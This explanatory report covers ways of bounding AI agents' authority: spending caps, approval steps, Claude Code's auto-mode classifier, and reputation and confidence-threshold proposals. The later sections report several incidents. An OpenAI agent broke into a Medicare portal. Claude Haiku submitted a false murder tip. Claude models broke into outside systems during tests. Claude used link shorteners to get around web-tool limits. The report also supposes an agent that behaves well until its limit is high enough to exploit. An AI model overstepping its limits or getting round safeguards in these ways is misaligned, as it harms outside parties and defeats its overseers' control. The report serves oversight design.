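A ten-minute delay in enforcing a spending cap is realistic. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* gives that figure for Google's Gemini models and says customers pay for any overshoot. For the newer Google Cloud caps, Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises enforcement "within minutes" for AI services. These caps rely on estimated costs because actual costs can take more than a day to appear. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit. That margin is enough for one agent, but 50 faulty agents each spending $10 a minute would overshoot by $5,000 in ten minutes.

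A cap that reserves each request's maximum cost before the request starts works like the accounting rule for refunds. If $3 is left and each request can cost at most $0.50, the software lets six requests start. When one finishes at a cost of $0.10, the other $0.40 becomes available again. The company has to know the most each request can cost, which it can control by limiting the length of the model's answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, checks at least one kind of purchase in advance. A customer can't buy a web domain if the price would put them over their spend limit.

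Amazon announced that spend limit in September 2026 and has so far opened it to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project. AWS says a customer will pay no more than the limit for the project in a month, before tax, whereas Google charges for any spending over its limit.

A cap can also cause losses. If a customer does nothing for 90 days after AWS pauses a project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. One optional control acts about four days before the customer would reach the limit and can delete a customised model, which the customer then has to retrain. Before relying on a cap, an overseer should check what happens when it triggers.

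Neither AWS nor Google asks for evidence before a customer raises a spending limit. AWS says the project's owner can increase the limit at any time. The spending counted against Google's cap resets to zero each month, and if someone lifts the cap before then, it stays off for the rest of the month unless they also set a higher amount. AWS also refuses limits below a cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, based partly on recent use. An agent that has been using too much can therefore push up the lowest limit its owner can set, until the owner shuts down some of what is running.

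### Permissions and approval steps

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, regardless of what those actions cost. An approval step makes the agent stop and ask before acting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to rely heavily on approval steps, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on several plans start in "auto mode", where a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky.

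Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change with evidence that approval steps had stopped working. Users approved 97% of requests about single actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

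The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the decline during a session fits Gomes and McPeak's account of Cursor, another coding tool, in which people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Claude Code users still rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. An overseer may therefore get more protection from reviewing a few whole plans than from approving hundreds of single steps.

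Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands still can't guarantee a limit on the damage. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but if an agent tried three different dangerous commands and the misses were independent, it would have a 30% chance of getting at least one through. Some limits therefore shouldn't depend on case-by-case judgment. For example, the classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, even if the user requests it, although the user can still leave auto mode.

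### How users extend autonomy

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them, but they also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with use. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%.

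Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often while the agent works. This is reasonable for work they can undo, such as edits to a draft, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something or sent a payment.

These figures show how people raise limits in practice, but not whether they have good reason to. Users see some results and learn which tasks the agent handles well. But people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product, which would leave experienced users who were satisfied or lucky. A long run of approvals also doesn't show how the approved actions turned out. Someone who approves 97% of requests without reading them would approve many bad actions and wouldn't learn about them until something broke.

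### Payment limits and authority that grows with trust

An agent that makes payments needs a spending limit. Tomašev and colleagues discuss AP2, a Google payment protocol in which a customer signs a digital mandate that lets an agent spend money and caps the losses from that spending. AP2 doesn't check the quality of the work, hold the money until someone has verified the work, or provide a way to reclaim a payment.

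Their own proposal would combine these steps. It distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from the trust that a particular overseer requires for a particular task. An agent that overseers trust little would face caps on each transaction and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. Software would automatically withdraw an agent's access if its reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious.

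The rules would also depend on whether someone can undo the work. An agent could hold a standing permission for routine, reversible tasks, but it would get access for high-stakes tasks only while doing them, sometimes after human approval. If a reversible task failed, the system could hand it to another agent. If a critical, irreversible task failed, the system would stop the work or bring in a person.

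Tomašev and colleagues propose a dispute period for settling work. The agent posts a deposit before it starts, and the work counts as successful unless the customer challenges it in time and posts a matching deposit. A panel decides cases that software can't resolve. An error discovered after the deadline would still lower the agent's reputation, but the agent would already have its deposit back and might owe nothing for the customer's loss.

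The paper acknowledges that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, and suggests separate credentials for each kind of work. That helps against an agent that is good at only one thing, but not against one that behaves well until its reputation has earned it a limit high enough to exploit. The paper also gives no formula for how much authority a given reputation should earn.

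*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Each action in it must fit what the user meant, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted procedure, and be within the agent's authority. For example, a travel-booking agent might be allowed to rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by at most $200, but have to ask about anything else.

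Software often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so the required confidence rises with the harm the action could do:

**probability that all four conditions hold ≥ threshold for an action of that severity**

Armesto and Kolb don't say how to set the threshold. One way is to find the point at which the action breaks even. If a correct refund saves $10 of staff time and a wrong one costs the whole refund, the threshold is refund ÷ (refund + $10):

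| Refund | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $20 | 66.7% |
| $200 | 95.2% |
| $2,000 | 99.5% |

A threshold for each action doesn't limit total losses. If the agent paid 1,000 refunds of $200, each with exactly 95.2% confidence, the company should expect about 48 mistakes and $9,500 in losses, nearly its whole budget. Armesto and Kolb recognise this problem and add a condition on the cumulative risk of a sequence of actions. They don't specify what that condition should be, but the accounting rule would fit.

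Nobody has yet shown that either proposal works. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and Armesto and Kolb describe theirs as a framework with hypotheses and a plan for testing them. An overseer can borrow the ideas, but should treat any specific reputation score or confidence threshold as a guess until someone checks it against known outcomes.

### Harm that came to light months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

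| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

While researching medical spending, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. OpenAI said it found no evidence that patients' records were accessed. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay. The extent of the harm was still unclear when the news broke, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems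 were potentially compromised.

The research task sounds harmless and would have cost little to run. An overseer who estimated the worst case from its description would have expected something like a bad report. The risk came from the agent's internet access combined with its ability to break into a server. OpenAI was also running it without the usual safeguards of its public models.

In a second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

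The tip did little damage because the site had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's own limits didn't stop it. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. On a site with a poorer spam filter, the same tip might have sent detectives after a false lead.

Under a 60-day waiting period, both actions would have counted as settled before the people affected had heard of them. For the refund company, 60 days makes sense because customers and banks check their payments, but nobody at Medicare or the police was looking for actions by an AI agent. A waiting period is much less useful when the people who could notice the harm don't know to look for it.

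Neither the Australian government nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to bear any loss, so actions like these should require prior approval or be banned rather than be covered by a loss budget.

#### A count that had to be reopened

Even a deliberate search can miss past harm. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. In August, its staff came across a set of records that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity.

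That second search also found all four known incidents again. This is a useful but small check, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, if each detection were independent.

In all four cases, the developers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anyone who counted these tests against a loss budget would have assumed that they couldn't harm outsiders. A budget allows any number of tests when their assumed worst-case loss is zero, so the overseer needs to check that the tests are isolated from the internet before the work starts.

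#### Cutting off access

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. In some, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases caused minimal harm. According to Fortune, the company attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

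Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This also stops harmless tests that need the web, but it means Anthropic doesn't have to predict which restriction a model will try to get around next. The search through old records is still necessary to find out what models did earlier.

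### Withdrawing authority in one domain

An overseer can sometimes restrict an agent without stopping it completely. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a city and on nearby freeways, and several drive into a construction closure on a freeway. The company could pause freeway rides and keep the city service running.

A good overall record wouldn't show that the freeway rides are safe. The taxis could have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and be no better than them on freeways, if they had 84% fewer in the city. This example assumes that 5% of the taxis' miles are on freeways and that human drivers have injury crashes equally often per mile on both kinds of road.

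The company should pause the freeway rides even if nobody has been hurt, because a taxi that ignores a closure could cause a worse accident than any in its crash record. The same reasoning applies to a refund agent that gets past its $200 cap.

### How close is this to a loss budget?

The cloud caps limit only spending on computing. They don't record whether the work was any good, so they can't set money aside for work whose result is still unknown or release it once the result is known. They reset each month whatever the results, and the owner can raise them at will. They are still worth using because runaway bills are a real loss.

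The move to auto mode comes closer to raising the limit based on evidence. Anthropic compared the classifier with human approval before making auto mode the default, and at first left it optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The published results cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker support for using auto mode in tasks such as sending emails or booking travel.

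The refund company can enforce its limit with existing products by giving the agent a separate payment account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft or automatic top-up. Staff add $200 to the account when a refund proves correct and nothing when it proves wrong. The balance then always equals the amount the agent can still refund under the accounting rule, and the payment processor declines any refund that the account can't cover.

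This works only if the agent can't access another account or add money to its own, and if someone else decides when a refund has settled. The company has to restrict the agent's access to other systems separately.
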